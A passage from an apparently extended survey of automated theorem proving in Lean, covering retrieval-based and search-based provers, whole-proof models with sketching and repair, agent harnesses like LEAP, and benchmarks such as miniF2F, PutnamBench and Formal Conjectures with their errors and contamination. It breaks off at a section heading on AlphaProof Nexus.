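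ReProver uses one network to turn the proof state and each fact in the library into vectors. It retrieves the 100 facts whose vectors are closest in direction to the state's, and adds them to the text that a second network uses to write the tactic. ReProver needs to compute the library's vectors only once. It considers only facts that the theorem may legally use, either from earlier in the same file or from imported files, which reduces the candidates from 130,262 to about 33,000 on average. Early versions often retrieved the wrong fact from the right file, so the training examples include wrong facts from the same file as the right one.

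Yang and colleagues also changed how they tested the prover. Mathlib often has several near-identical theorems in a row. Two of its lemmas about conjugates of quaternions, for example, have the same one-line proof, `rw [conj_mul, conj_conj]`. If a random split puts one in the training set and the other in the test set, a model can solve the test problem from memory. In their novel-premises split, every test proof uses at least one fact that no training proof uses.

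| Prover (one attempt, 10 minutes) | Random split | Novel-premises split |
|---|---|---|
| `tidy`, a Mathlib tactic without learning | 23.8% | 5.3% |
| GPT-4 proposing tactics | 29.0% | 7.4% |
| ReProver without retrieval | 47.6% | 23.2% |
| ReProver | 51.2% | 26.3% |

The choice of split affects ReProver's score far more than retrieval does. Moving to the novel-premises split halves the score, while retrieval adds only three to four points on either split. One reason retrieval adds so little is that, on the novel-premises split, the retriever's top ten results contained only 27.6% of the facts that the human proofs used.

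Later retrievers are much larger. Reaper-1's has about 8 billion parameters, while the prover has 1.7 billion. Wang and colleagues replaced this retriever in turn with two of Lean's built-in selectors that use no learning, without retraining the prover. Reaper-1 solved 195 miniF2F problems with the learned retriever, 185 with a selector based on SInE, and 165 with MePo. A simple filter therefore provides most of the learned retriever's benefit on competition problems, which draw on a fairly small part of the library.

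### NanoProof, an open prover from 2026

Neither data nor code that others could run was released for HyperTree Proof Search, its successor ABEL, or Google DeepMind's prover AlphaProof. *NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026) rebuilt this kind of system in Lean 4 and released its data, training code and model. Its single network, with about a billion parameters, both proposes tactics and estimates how deep the remaining proof will be.

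NanoProof first trained on 10 billion tokens of mathematical text, then on about 258,000 proof steps from Mathlib. Preparing these steps took considerable work, because people write compact proofs in which one command may contain many steps. Kripner and Straka's extraction tool splits such commands into small tactics, identifies which goal each one affects, and reruns the result in Lean to check that it is still a proof. Finally, NanoProof attempted theorems from a set of about 97,000 competition-style statements and trained further on the proofs it found. It used an AlphaProof-style search with six candidate tactics at a time, each at most 24 tokens long.

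The first two stages took 16 hours on four Nvidia A100 GPUs, and the last took 45 hours on four AMD accelerators. NanoProof solved 50.8% of the miniF2F test problems within 16 attempts each. By Kripner and Straka's estimates, it used about 7 times less computing than ABEL, 90 times less than HyperTree Proof Search, and more than 10,000 times less than AlphaProof, which is a much stronger prover. These ratios are rough because the systems ran on different hardware and Lean versions, and because NanoProof's total leaves out the computing needed to translate its training problems into Lean, which others had already done.

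The search takes many unnecessary steps. In one run, 18% of otherwise valid tactics led back to a goal that was already on the same path, and NanoProof discarded them. It also tries to delete unnecessary steps from each finished proof, and in one run this shortened 59% of the proofs that had more than one tactic. One proof that x² + 49 = (x + 7i)(x − 7i) had 30 tactics, most of which rearranged terms needlessly. The three tactics `rw [← sub_eq_zero]`, `ring_nf` and `norm_num` were enough. Training on the shortened proofs keeps the model from learning to imitate the unnecessary steps.

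Larger models in this style do better. Reaper-1 started from a general language model and reached 79.9% on miniF2F within 32 attempts. *Scaling up Multi-Turn Off-Policy RL* (Xin, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes BFS-Prover-V2, which pooled the results of many searches and solved 82.4% of the benchmark with 7 billion parameters and 86.1% with 32 billion.

### From single tactics to longer pieces

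Step-by-step search works well when Lean's automation can complete most of the proof and the prover only has to find the right command. One miniF2F problem defines a function by f(n) = n − 3 for n ≥ 1000 and f(n) = f(f(n + 5)) for smaller n, and the task is to prove that f(84) = 997. BFS-Prover-V2 proved it with the single tactic `simp [h₁, h₀]`, which applies the two rules until nothing is left to simplify. DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model that writes whole proofs at once, calculated the values one by one in more than 2,000 lines. Xin and colleagues attribute the difference to the feedback BFS-Prover-V2 gets from Lean at every step. The example is hand-picked, however, and a whole-proof model could write the same line.

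Search takes a lot of computation mainly because it has to try many steps, and beyond a certain point more searching adds little. Raising the limit from 512 to 8,192 rounds of search per attempt, a 16-fold increase, let Reaper-1 solve 195 miniF2F problems instead of 188. Better policies would help, but a larger model takes longer to write each tactic.

A model that sees only the current state also has nowhere to record a plan. When Xin and colleagues had a general-purpose model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, propose intermediate lemmas for BFS-Prover-V2 to prove in turn, the score on miniF2F rose from 86.1% to 95.1%. They gained less from moving to a model more than four times the size.

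Even step-by-step provers can come to write longer tactics during training. Wang and colleagues compared versions of Reaper-1 on 151 problems that all of them solved. Between the start and end of reinforcement learning, the average proof shrank from 21.7 steps to 5.2, while the median tactic grew from 19 characters to 66. The later tactics often introduced an intermediate claim or chained several commands together, and Lean took more than three times as long to run a typical one. This happened partly because the training objective penalizes every tactic equally, however much it contains. The drop in the number of steps therefore overstates the reduction in work.

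Developers also moved to longer pieces because they require less specialized setup. A step-by-step prover needs proofs cut into states and tactics, a fast connection to Lean and a search program. A general language model can write a whole proof as ordinary text, so developers can use the strongest available model with little adaptation. By 2025 the best systems that worked this way had solved nearly all of miniF2F, but they used far more computing power than a prover like NanoProof. Kripner and Straka consider it an open question which approach would do better with equal computing power.

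## How do language models plan, write and repair whole proofs?

A whole-proof model takes a theorem's statement and generates a complete proof, which Lean then checks. The model gets no proof states while writing, so it has to predict what each tactic will do, and one mistake makes the proof fail. Developers therefore sample many attempts and report pass@k, the share of problems solved by at least one of k attempts.

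Attempts succeed more often if the model reasons in prose before it writes any Lean. *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025) tested a model with 671 billion parameters both ways on miniF2F. When the model wrote only Lean, it used about 760 tokens per proof and solved 76.7% of the problems within 1,024 attempts. When it reasoned first, it used about 6,750 tokens per proof but solved 82.4% within 32 attempts, so it generated less than a third as much text in total. Allowing 256 times as many attempts added only 6.5 percentage points. Later gains came mostly from planning the proof and from reusing the output of failed attempts.

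### Sketching a proof before filling it in

*Draft, Sketch, and Prove* (Jiang, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) splits formal proving into three stages. A person or a language model drafts an informal proof. A language model translates the draft into a formal sketch, an outline whose intermediate claims have no proofs yet. Automated provers then try to prove each claim.

One of their examples is that 10a ≤ 28a² + 1 for every real number a. The informal proof completes the square: 28(a − 5/28)² is never negative, and it equals 28a² − 10a + 25/28, which is less than 28a² − 10a + 1. They worked in Isabelle, but a shorter version of their sketch looks like this in Lean:

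```
theorem square_bound (a : ℝ) : 10 * a ≤ 28 * a ^ 2 + 1 := by
  have h1 : 0 ≤ (a - 5 / 28) ^ 2 := by sorry
  have h2 : 28 * (a - 5 / 28) ^ 2
      = 28 * a ^ 2 - 10 * a + 25 / 28 := by sorry
  linarith
```

Each `have` states an intermediate claim, and `sorry` is a placeholder that Lean accepts in place of a proof, with a warning. The last line, `linarith`, derives the theorem by combining equations and inequalities. Lean has therefore confirmed that h1 and h2 are enough to prove the theorem, and the prover can work on each claim separately.

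On miniF2F, the automated provers solved 20.9% of the problems by themselves and 39.3% with sketches based on human proofs. They solved almost as many, 38.9%, when the sketches were based on drafts from a language model, which wrote 100 for each problem. A flawed draft can still be useful, since Isabelle checks only the formal proof.

DeepSeek-Prover-V2 uses language models for the last stage too. A large general model, DeepSeek-V3, writes the informal reasoning and the Lean sketch, and a prover with 7 billion parameters tries to fill the gaps. The prover receives each gap as a separate theorem, with the earlier claims as assumptions, so its proof of h2 could use h1. Ren and colleagues assembled proofs of hundreds of theorems that the small prover could not prove directly. They used these proofs, paired with DeepSeek-V3's reasoning, to train a model that plans and writes a whole proof in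 one go. During training, the model's proofs often departed from its plan, so Ren and colleagues penalized proofs that left out planned lemmas. The penalty improved accuracy, especially on complex theorems.

Asking a model for subgoals isn't always enough. *Leanabell-Prover-V2* (2025) reports consistently low success rates when a model was only prompted to decompose problems. A sketch can also pass Lean's checks but be impossible to complete. If h2 above ended in 5/28 instead of 25/28, Lean would still accept the sketch, but h2 would be false, as setting a = 0 shows.

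ByteDance's *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) therefore tries to both prove and disprove each lemma. If it disproves a lemma, it revises the sketch. If it finds neither a proof nor a disproof, it breaks the lemma down further. ByteDance trained the model that writes the sketches with a reward that required at least three lemmas, a sketch that Lean accepts and a high score from a language-model judge. A sketch failed if even one lemma was false.

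### Repairing a failed attempt

Suppose a prover tries to prove h1 with `linarith`. The attempt fails, and Lean returns a message like this one, written here as an illustration:

```
linarith failed to find a contradiction
a : ℝ
a✝ : (a - 5 / 28) ^ 2 < 0
⊢ False
```

`linarith` assumed that the square was negative and could not derive a contradiction, because it doesn't use the fact that squares are never negative. Mathlib has this fact under the name `sq_nonneg`. A model that can interpret the message can supply the fact, and the tactic `ring` proves h2 by expanding both sides:

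```
theorem square_bound (a : ℝ) : 10 * a ≤ 28 * a ^ 2 + 1 := by
  have h1 : 0 ≤ (a - 5 / 28) ^ 2 := sq_nonneg (a - 5 / 28)
  have h2 : 28 * (a - 5 / 28) ^ 2
      = 28 * a ^ 2 - 10 * a + 25 / 28 := by ring
  linarith
```

In *Goedel-Prover-V2*, Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025) trained models with 8 and 32 billion parameters to repair their own failed proofs. When a proof fails, the model receives the proof, its earlier reasoning and Lean's error messages, and writes a new version. With up to two repairs per attempt, the larger model solved 90.4% of miniF2F within 32 attempts, compared with 88.1% without repair. On PutnamBench, a harder set of 644 university competition problems, it solved 57 with repair and 43 without.

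Part of this gain comes from writing more proofs, since an attempt with two repairs can contain three proofs. Without repair, the model needed 128 attempts to reach 90.5% on miniF2F, so allowing two repairs helped about as much as quadrupling the attempts. Allowing up to five repairs had a much clearer advantage. The model then solved 92.7% within 32 attempts, or at most 192 proofs, while it solved 92.2% with 8,192 attempts without repair. When Lin and colleagues let the model revise but withheld the error messages, its score dropped significantly, so the messages help in addition to the extra tries.

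### Keeping the lemmas that work

A model that rewrites a whole proof can break parts that were already correct. ByteDance's first system, *Seed-Prover* (Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2025), avoids this by writing intermediate claims as separate lemmas before the main theorem. In the example, Lean would check h1 and h2 as separate lemmas. If h2 failed, the system would keep h1 and could combine it with lemmas from other attempts.

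Seed-Prover has three settings, which use increasing amounts of computation:

- The light setting makes 8 to 16 attempts and refines each one up to 8 to 16 times, in one or two hours. It proved a problem from the 2022 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) that had otherwise taken up to 8,192 separate attempts.
- The medium setting also runs a separate round of refinement on each difficult lemma. Its proofs can exceed 1,000 lines. It raised the number of PutnamBench problems solved from 201 to 331.
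- The heavy setting first proposes about 5,000 conjectures about the problem, for example that an unknown function is injective or periodic. It tries to prove or disprove each one, and over several days it collects thousands of proved facts. It then passes a few hundred of the best to the medium setting.

The heavy setting doesn't need a plan for the whole proof, so it can help when the model can't outline a solution. Among the proved facts, it favors those the prover rarely managed to prove, because such lemmas often turned out to be crucial.

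Seed-Prover 1.5 moved many of these decisions into the model. In one attempt, the model can submit a lemma to Lean, search Mathlib or run a Python program, up to 28 times and in any order. Lemmas that pass stay in its context for later steps. Reinforcement learning rewarded only finished proofs, yet the average number of tool calls fell from about 15 to 10 as accuracy rose. The trained model alone solved 54% of PutnamBench, and the full system, which adds informal proofs, sketches and repeated decomposition, solved 88%.

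### LEAP: a general model with a graph of goals

An agent harness is the code around a language model that gives it tools, memory and a procedure for long tasks. A harness can combine planning, repair and reuse without retraining the model. Kung, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LEAP*, built one around Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general model with no special training for proving theorems in Lean. LEAP handles each goal as follows:

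1. The model writes an informal proof, translates it into Lean and revises it in response to error messages.
2. If this fails, the model plans a set of lemmas and writes a Lean sketch that proves the goal from them. Only the new lemmas may contain `sorry`.
3. Lean checks the sketch, and a language model acting as reviewer judges whether the lemmas are relevant and easier than the goal.
4. LEAP adds the accepted lemmas to its graph as new goals and works on them in the same way. If a plan stops looking promising, it goes back and tries another.

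The graph has the same AND-OR structure as the trees in HyperTree Proof Search, with plans in place of tactics and whole lemmas as goals. If two plans share a lemma, LEAP has to prove it only once. The model can also add lemmas that the current plan doesn't need but a later one might. LEAP rejects any addition that would make the reasoning circular.

Kung and colleagues tested LEAP on Lean-IMO-Bench, their set of 60 olympiad-style problems, half basic and half advanced. LEAP solved 42 of them (70%) in two runs per problem. The researchers report that general models without a harness solved under 10%, but in their detailed results Gemini alone solved 7, or about 12%, within 128 attempts per problem. Gemini alone solved no more when given correct informal proofs to translate, which suggests that its main difficulty was writing valid Lean. Of LEAP's 18 failures, 12 were in geometry, which is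 notoriously hard to formalize in Lean, and 6 were in advanced combinatorics.

Kung and colleagues also tested parts of the design separately:

- **Revision.** Gemini solved 11 of the 30 basic problems with a single attempt and up to 20 revisions, compared with 6 in 128 independent attempts.
- **Shared lemmas.** When each plan had to prove its own lemmas, as in a tree, LEAP solved 34 of the 60 problems instead of 42.
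- **The reviewer.** LEAP solved one hard problem from the 2025 Putnam competition within two runs, but failed in all eight runs without the reviewer. In one failure, the model unfolded some definitions to make a new lemma, then folded them back and proposed the original goal as the next lemma. Lean accepted each step, but the proof got no closer to completion.

The first two results are fairly strong evidence that revision and shared lemmas help. The reviewer test used only one problem, so it shows that the reviewer can matter but not how often.

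### Do specialized provers still have an advantage?

Numina-Lean-Agent gives a general coding agent access to Lean and search tools. It has no training specific to proving, according to the survey by Jiang and colleagues. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (Ju, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes Aristotle, from the company Harmonic, as combining a model fine-tuned for proof search with Monte Carlo tree search and informal reasoning. Hilbert uses a general model, Gemini, to plan and a specialized one, Goedel-Prover-V2, to prove the pieces. Kung and colleagues compared all three with LEAP on Lean-IMO-Bench.

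| System | Specialized prover? | Basic (of 30) | Advanced (of 30) | Budget per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-V2, 32B | yes | 3 | 0 | 128 attempts |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | no | 6 | 1 | 128 attempts |
| Hilbert | in part | 11 | 2 | 2 runs |
| Aristotle | in part | 23 | 6 | 2 runs |
| Numina-Lean-Agent with Gemini 3.1 Pro | no | 13 | 7 | 2 runs |
| Numina-Lean-Agent with Claude Opus 4.5 | no | 23 | 13 | 2 runs |
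| LEAP with Gemini 3.1 Pro | no | 25 | 17 | 2 runs |

The harness makes a large difference. Gemini solved 7 problems alone, 20 in Numina's harness and 42 in LEAP. The model matters too, since Numina's harness solved 36 with Opus 4.5 as the main model and Gemini as a discussion partner. The score of 20 may be unfairly low, because Kung and colleagues had to adapt Numina's harness to run with only Gemini. They also created LEAP and the benchmark, Lean-IMO-Bench, although its problems come from an earlier informal benchmark.

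A prover no longer needs specialized training to be among the best. LEAP and Numina-Lean-Agent, which use general models, solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam competition. Of the specially trained provers, Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 11 and Aristotle solved 9. Specialized training may still be worthwhile when a model has to write a proof without a harness. Kung and colleagues cite two benchmarks on which general models often did worse than specialized provers, although Gemini beat Goedel-Prover-V2 on their own benchmark. A small specialized model may also prove the many easy lemmas in a long proof with less compute. Kung and colleagues consider combining such a model with a general one promising but did not test this in LEAP. Hilbert already combines the two and did much worse than LEAP.

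None of these comparisons gives the systems equal budgets. Two long runs may use much more computation than 128 short attempts, or much less. For the 2025 Putnam problems, LEAP's reported running time totaled 822 minutes and Numina-Lean-Agent's totaled 3,889, but they used different models and settings, and Numina's developers did not report token counts. Jiang and colleagues point out that a harness can increase specialization, parallel sampling and total computation at once, so measuring its contribution requires tests with matched budgets.

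A larger token budget is unlikely to explain LEAP's success on the first Putnam problem. LEAP solved it with about 140,000 tokens, while Gemini alone failed in 128 attempts. Those attempts would have used fewer tokens in total only if they averaged less than about 1,100 each, which is very short for a model that reasons before it writes.

The revision experiment, in which each model had one attempt and up to 20 revisions, is the closest thing to a matched test of general and specialized models. Gemini solved 11 of the 30 basic problems and Goedel-Prover-V2 solved 2. But Gemini may cost far more per attempt than Goedel-Prover-V2, which has 32 billion parameters, and Goedel-Prover-V2's reinforcement learning covered only the first repair after a failure. The experiment shows that Gemini made better use of a long series of error messages, but not which model would prove more theorems for the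 same money.

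## What formal libraries and benchmarks exist, and what can they still measure?

Provers learn from libraries of formal mathematics and from statements and proofs that programs generate. Researchers compare provers on benchmarks, which are sets of statements to prove. Since July 2025 the best systems have solved nearly every problem in miniF2F, the most widely used benchmark, so researchers have moved to harder sets, including one with open problems.

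### Collections for training

The main collections differ in what they count as one item. In the table below, the figures for Isabelle's Archive of Formal Proofs, Mathlib and INT come from Li and colleagues, and the CoqGym figure comes from Zheng, Han and Polu's *MiniF2F* (2021).

| Collection | One item | Number of items |
|---|---|---|
| TPTP | a problem for an automated prover: axioms and a conjecture | 15,500 in one 2026 experiment |
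| Mizar problems | a library theorem in first-order logic, with the facts its human proof used | 57,880 |
| Archive of Formal Proofs | an Isabelle proof | 250,000 in 2024 |
| Mathlib | a Lean proof | 140,000 in 2024 |
| CoqGym | a human-written Rocq proof | 71,000 |
| LeanDojo | a tactic from a Mathlib proof, with the proof state before it | 217,776 |
| INT | a computer-generated inequality problem | 1.5 million |

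Mathlib and the Archive have grown since 2024. CoqGym, LeanDojo and HOList, which covers the proof assistant HOL Light, also let a model try its own proof steps and see the results.

Other collections are translated from informal mathematics. To build Lean Workbook, researchers had a model translate mathematical questions into Lean. They removed translations that Lean rejected, had language models judge the rest, and had people diagnose the remaining errors before the next round of translation. Lean Workbook provides statements, and a prover has to find the proofs. *DeepSeek-Prover* (2024) describes a similar collection of translated competition problems that also includes proofs its model found.

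A rule-based generator such as INT builds theorems by applying inference rules repeatedly, so every theorem comes with a proof and the developers can control the difficulty. But Li and colleagues observe that these theorems are often less complex and of lower quality than those written by humans.

Comparing these sizes would be misleading. The theorem `chain` is one statement with one proof, three tactics and five lines. Written with the proof term `h3 (h2 h1)`, it has two lines and no tactics. The proof language affects size even more. GPT-f's proofs of miniF2F problems averaged 20.3 steps in Metamath and 2.5 in Lean, although it solved far fewer problems in Metamath. The number of items also depends on how proofs are divided. For *FormalML*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) cut existing Lean proofs into separate exercises, and a nine-line proof could give them up to nine one-line or four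 two-line exercises.

The table shows more proofs in the Archive than in Mathlib, yet *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which presents a Google DeepMind benchmark, calls Mathlib the largest formal mathematics library available. Both can be right, partly because the Archive also contains a lot of computer science.

### How much mathematics is formal?

The formal mathematical literature is a small fraction of the size of the informal literature. As a rough indication, NanoProof was trained on 10 billion tokens of mathematical text and about 258,000 proof steps from Mathlib. Even at 100 tokens per step, the proof steps would total only 26 million tokens, or about 1/400 of the text. Li and colleagues judged in 2024 that the existing libraries were large enough to train models with billions of parameters but too small for models with hundreds of billions.

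Formal Conjectures contains 2,923 research-level statements that mathematicians have already proved informally, and its maintainers know of formal proofs for 42% of them. The share is probably lower for mathematics as a whole, because the collection favors number theory and combinatorics and leaves out most results that would be hard to state with Mathlib's definitions. Even so, the maintainers had to write 251 files of definitions and lemmas that Mathlib lacked.

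### miniF2F from 29.2% to 99.6%

Zheng and colleagues released miniF2F in 2021 to let researchers compare provers across proof assistants. It has 488 statements, half for testing and half for validation. Of the 244 test problems, 80 come from mathematics competitions, including 20 from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Another 130 come from MATH, a collection of informal exercises, and Zheng and colleagues added 34 of their own. Nearly all are in algebra, number theory or inequalities, because geometry and combinatorics were hard to state in most proof assistants.

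| Date | System | Test score | Largest budget per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2021 | GPT-f for Lean | 29.2% | 8 searches, up to 16,384 tactics in total |
| May 2022 | HyperTree Proof Search | 41.0% | 64 searches |
| August 2024 | DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 | 63.5% | 32 searches of 6,400 model outputs each |
| April 2025 | DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 88.9% | 8,192 whole proofs |
| July 2025 | Seed-Prover | 99.6% | repeated refinement, with no fixed total |

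The budgets are in different units because the systems work differently. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 averaged about 6,750 tokens per whole proof, so 8,192 attempts come to about 55 million tokens. GPT-f wrote one tactic at a time, so if each averaged 20 tokens, its budget was about 330,000 tokens. Seed-Prover's attempts depend on which lemmas have already failed, so its total varies from problem to problem.

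Allowing more attempts per problem can raise a prover's score considerably. DeepSeek-Prover solved 30.0% of the test problems when it wrote only its most likely proof, and 50.0% with 65,536 attempts. Comparing whole-proof models at 32 attempts per problem helps separate better models from those that were given more attempts. The figures below combine results from *Goedel-Prover* (2025), *DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5* (2024), Lin and colleagues, and Jiang and colleagues.

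| Model | 32 attempts | Larger budget |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover, May 2024 | 46.1% | 50.0% (65,536 attempts) |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, August 2024 | 50.0% | 63.5% (204,800 outputs, with tree search) |
| Goedel-Prover, February 2025 | 57.6% | 64.7% (25,600 attempts) |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2, April 2025 | 82.4% | 88.9% (8,192 attempts) |
| Goedel-Prover-V2, August 2025 | 88.1% | 92.2% (8,192 attempts) |

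The score at 32 attempts rose by 42 percentage points in 15 months, so most of the progress did not come from sampling more proofs. Part of it came from larger models, since DeepSeek-Prover-V2 has 671 billion parameters and the earlier DeepSeek models have 7 billion. But its 7-billion-parameter version also reached 75.6%. The newer models also generate much longer reasoning, so one attempt takes more compute than it did in 2024.

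A prover's score depends partly on the proof assistant. When Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-f in Metamath, it solved only 1.6% of the problems in eight attempts. A simple search through a fixed list of Lean tactics, with no learning, solved 18.0%. One problem that GPT-f solved only in Lean was to show that ab ≤ 1 if a² + b² = 2. Its proof gives the tactic `nlinarith` the facts that a², b² and (a − b)² are never negative. Lean's automation does the algebra, but it failed on this problem without those hints.

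### Errors in miniF2F

Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025), in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, compared every miniF2F statement with its informal source and corrected over 300 of the 488 Lean statements. Sixteen were impossible to prove as written because of errors such as missing brackets or the wrong library function, and 13 of these were in the test set. No prover could therefore score above 94.7% on the original test set, so the scores near 99% must come from partly corrected versions.

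Many other statements were easier than the original problems. Some covered only non-negative numbers when the original covered all real numbers. Others included the answer. A competition problem may require finding every function with a certain property, but Zheng and colleagues usually had to put the answer in the formal statement, so the prover only had to show that it was correct. They acknowledged that this is sometimes much easier.

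Ospanov and colleagues released one corrected version that keeps these supplied answers and a harder one that follows the competitions, including their multiple-choice options. Goedel-Prover-V2 solved 82.0% of the original test set, 74.2% of the corrected version and 72.5% of the competition version. On the 45 test problems that the original had simplified most, its score fell from 42 to 36 after the correction, and the older DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5's score fell from 21 to 10.

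miniF2F can no longer rank the best systems because so few of its problems remain unsolved. *MechMath* (2026) describes a system that solved 242 of the test problems, one fewer than *Seed-Prover*, a difference that could easily be due to chance or to a correction to a problem statement. The benchmark is still useful for comparing provers that are small or that need little computation, such as NanoProof at 50.8%, and for measuring how much computation a system needs to reach a given score.

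### PutnamBench and the 2025 Putnam competition

PutnamBench contains problems from the Putnam, a competition for undergraduates in the United States and Canada, from 1962 onward. Its statements are available in Lean, and many also in Isabelle and Rocq. In February 2025, Goedel-Prover took first place on the leaderboard by solving 7 of 644 problems. Seed-Prover solved 331 of 657 in July, and *Seed-Prover 1.5* reported 580 of 660 in December. The maintainers kept adding problems, so scores from different months don't refer to exactly the same set.

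Seed-Prover 1.5 ran for up to about 10 days on one Nvidia H20 chip per problem. Each doubling of computation let it solve roughly the same number of additional problems, and it found some proofs only after about two days of searching. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof had solved 56.1% with about 500 chip-days per problem, but it used Google's own chips, which are not directly comparable.

LEAP and Numina-Lean-Agent solved all 12 problems from the 2025 competition. Seed-Prover 1.5 solved all but A5 within nine hours, using up to 40 chip-days per problem. New competition problems are useful tests because a model can't have trained on their solutions if its training ended before the competition. But with only 12 problems, each one changes the score by about eight percentage points, and solutions soon appear online.

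### Harder tests

Newer benchmarks cover more advanced mathematics or test skills that competition problems don't require. Jiang and colleagues describe several.

| Benchmark | Content |
|---|---|
| FATE-H | 100 algebra problems at the level of honors or graduate exams |
| FATE-X | 100 algebra problems at the level of PhD qualifying exams or beyond |
| FormalProofBench | 200 private problems at advanced undergraduate and graduate level, for agents with access to Lean |
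| MA-ProofBench | 200 theorems in analysis, half at undergraduate and half at PhD-qualifying level |
| TaoBench | problems that use unfamiliar but mathematically equivalent definitions |
| RLMEval | tasks from active formalization projects |

TaoBench tests whether a prover trained on Mathlib can solve problems that use different definitions. For example, Mathlib defines the limit of a sequence using a general notion called a filter, while most textbooks use an epsilon and a whole number N. A prover that can use Mathlib's lemmas about limits may still fail when a problem uses the textbook definition, because none of those lemmas applies directly.

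Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 80 problems in FATE-H and 33 in FATE-X. Goedel-Prover-V2, which had solved 86 PutnamBench problems, solved 2 in FATE-H and none in FATE-X with 64 attempts per problem. The difference is probably because FATE problems depend more on Mathlib than Putnam problems do. Seed-Prover 1.5 searched Mathlib about ten times per attempt on FATE-H, but only once or twice on Putnam problems. Its developers attribute the failures on FATE-X partly to gaps in Mathlib, so a low score there may reflect the library as well as the prover.

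### Formal Conjectures, a benchmark with open problems

Google DeepMind and outside contributors have maintained Formal Conjectures since May 2025. Its 7,559 Lean statements include 1,642 open research problems and 2,923 solved ones. The other 2,994 are textbook results, basic facts about new definitions, and tests that those definitions behave as intended. Many of the open problems come from lists of questions by Paul Erdős, and others from Wikipedia, recent papers and the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences. If a problem asks for a number, the statement leaves it blank, so the prover has to find the answer and prove it correct.

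The collection keeps changing, so its maintainers also publish fixed sets of 100 statements. As far as they knew, all 100 statements in the first open set were unsolved when they chose them. Early runs of Gemini 3.1 Pro, AlphaProof and AlphaProof Nexus, which combines the two, solved none. The maintainers have since reclassified 17 as solved. Thirteen have formal proofs, one follows from another new result, and three had already been settled in earlier literature.

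The fixed set of non-open statements is easier. It contains 50 solved research problems, and the rest are tests, basic facts and textbook results.

| Model | One reply | With Lean tools or search |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 22.2% | 66.0% (within AlphaProof Nexus) |
| GPT 5.6 Luna | 26.5% | 62.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 27.7% | 59.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 38.6% | 68.0% |
| AlphaProof | not applicable | 48.7% |

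Access to Lean raised scores more than switching to the best of these language models did. But the tool-using systems had much larger budgets, up to $100 per problem, and stronger models have appeared since these tests.

Open problems are especially hard to state correctly because nobody has a proof that would reveal a mistake. Contributors have fixed 291 unfaithful statements. Some errors are in the Lean translation, while others come from an unstated convention or a mistake in the original source. Erdős Problem 978 originally asked whether a polynomial f takes infinitely many values that no prime's (k − 2)th power divides. If the (k − 2)th power of some prime divides every value of f, the answer is trivially no. Attempts to formalize the problem led to a corrected version that excludes such polynomials.

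Automated provers help to find such errors. The maintainers regularly have AlphaProof try to prove and disprove the statements, and when it succeeds, it is usually because the statement contains a mistake. A later audit still found 14 unfaithful statements in the fixed set of non-open problems. Four were impossible to prove, three were weaker than intended, and seven had a slightly different meaning but were at least as hard as the originals. These errors have little effect on the scores above, but a single error in the statement of an open problem can mean that a claimed solution proves something else, so the maintainers inspect every claimed solution by hand.

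### Contamination

A benchmark is contaminated if a model has trained on its problems or their solutions. This is hard to rule out for miniF2F and PutnamBench, because solutions to most of their problems have been online for years. Ospanov and colleagues found that two models trained to translate problems into Lean did worse on the corrected miniF2F than on the original, while o4-mini, a general model from OpenAI, did better. This is some indirect evidence of contamination, since the specialized models may have learned the original's wording, but the corrected statements may also have suited them less.

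A score on a contaminated benchmark can still be informative, because a model that has memorized an informal solution still has to turn it into a valid Lean proof. Gemini solved no more Lean-IMO-Bench problems when Kung and colleagues gave it correct informal proofs. Memorized Lean proofs would be more serious, because the model could copy them.

Each way of preventing contamination has a drawback. FormalProofBench keeps its problems private, so outsiders can't check individual results. The miniCTX-v2 benchmark uses theorems formalized after November 2024, which helps only until newer models train on them. Seed-Prover solved 81.8% of these theorems, and o4-mini solved 44.3%. Open problems give the best protection because there is no solution to memorize, but three problems listed as open already had solutions, so "open" may only mean that the maintainers hadn't found the answer.

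### What a supplied statement leaves out

In most of these benchmarks, the prover receives a finished Lean statement and a library that already contains the definitions it needs. Trained people took about 15 minutes to write each miniF2F statement and about half that to review it. When Seed-Prover attempted the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, human experts first translated the problems into Lean.

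Ospanov and colleagues measured how a prover's score changes when a model must first translate the problems into Lean. On the competition version of miniF2F, Goedel-Prover-V2 solved 72.5% of the problems when it received the correct Lean statements. When another model translated the problems, and only proofs of the original problems counted, the score was 61.5%.

Competition problems also leave out much of the everyday work of formalization. A mathematician working on a long proof often wants a tool to fill one small gap, using definitions and lemmas from the same project. *FormalML* tests this with 4,937 gaps from Lean proofs about optimization and probability. Most of the original proofs were a single line, but the prover may have to handle many assumptions, and 1,547 of the gaps require specific facts from Mathlib or the project. Yang and colleagues found that provers did much worse on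 gaps whose original proofs were longer. Writing out reasoning first did not improve accuracy and often wasted tokens, although it had helped DeepSeek-Prover-V2 on miniF2F.

Research also requires choosing a question and finding relevant earlier work. ByteDance's researchers point out that competition problems are designed so that solvers don't need to know particular papers, while progress in research usually depends on combining ideas from many. To do this, a prover would have to find the relevant papers, reason from their results and formalize whatever Mathlib lacks. Scores on miniF2F and PutnamBench don't measure any of these skills.

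## What have machine provers done on open problems and large formalizations?

Companies that announce a solution to an open problem rarely report how many other problems their model tried and failed to solve. Three studies from 2026 do report this, and all three count only complete Lean proofs as solutions. The best systems solved between 2.5% and 44% of the problems, depending mostly on which problems the researchers chose.

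### AlphaProof Nexus on 845 open statements

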